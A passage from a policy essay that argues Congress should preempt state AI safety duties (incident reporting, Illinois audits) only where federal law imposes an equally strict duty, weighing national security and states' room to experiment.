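National security is a better reason for federal action. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. They also have testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whereas Cal OES has no power to test a model. But Congress could give federal officials more power over dangerous models without removing state disclosure requirements, since a federal emergency order would not interfere with an Illinois audit.

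The main argument for leaving the states some freedom, made by CSIS, is that they can try different approaches before Congress chooses one. The states have already adopted two different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois will soon show whether yearly audits find anything useful.

It is hard for states to run separate experiments with frameworks when their laws cover the same few companies. If a developer writes one framework to satisfy New York and uses it in California too, nobody can compare the results of the two laws. This is less of a problem for audits. Illinois can still show whether qualified auditors exist, what they charge and whether they find breaches. A federal law that displaced the Illinois act in 2027 would end that trial before the first audit began.

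The best compromise would be for Congress to displace a state duty only where federal law imposes one at least as strict. Illinois's equivalence clause already applies a similar test, but it is too rigid because it is all-or-nothing. Congress could apply the test to each duty separately. A federal incident-reporting rule with a 72-hour deadline and an equally broad definition of an incident would then replace all three state reporting duties. The Illinois audit requirement would remain until federal law required an equally thorough audit.
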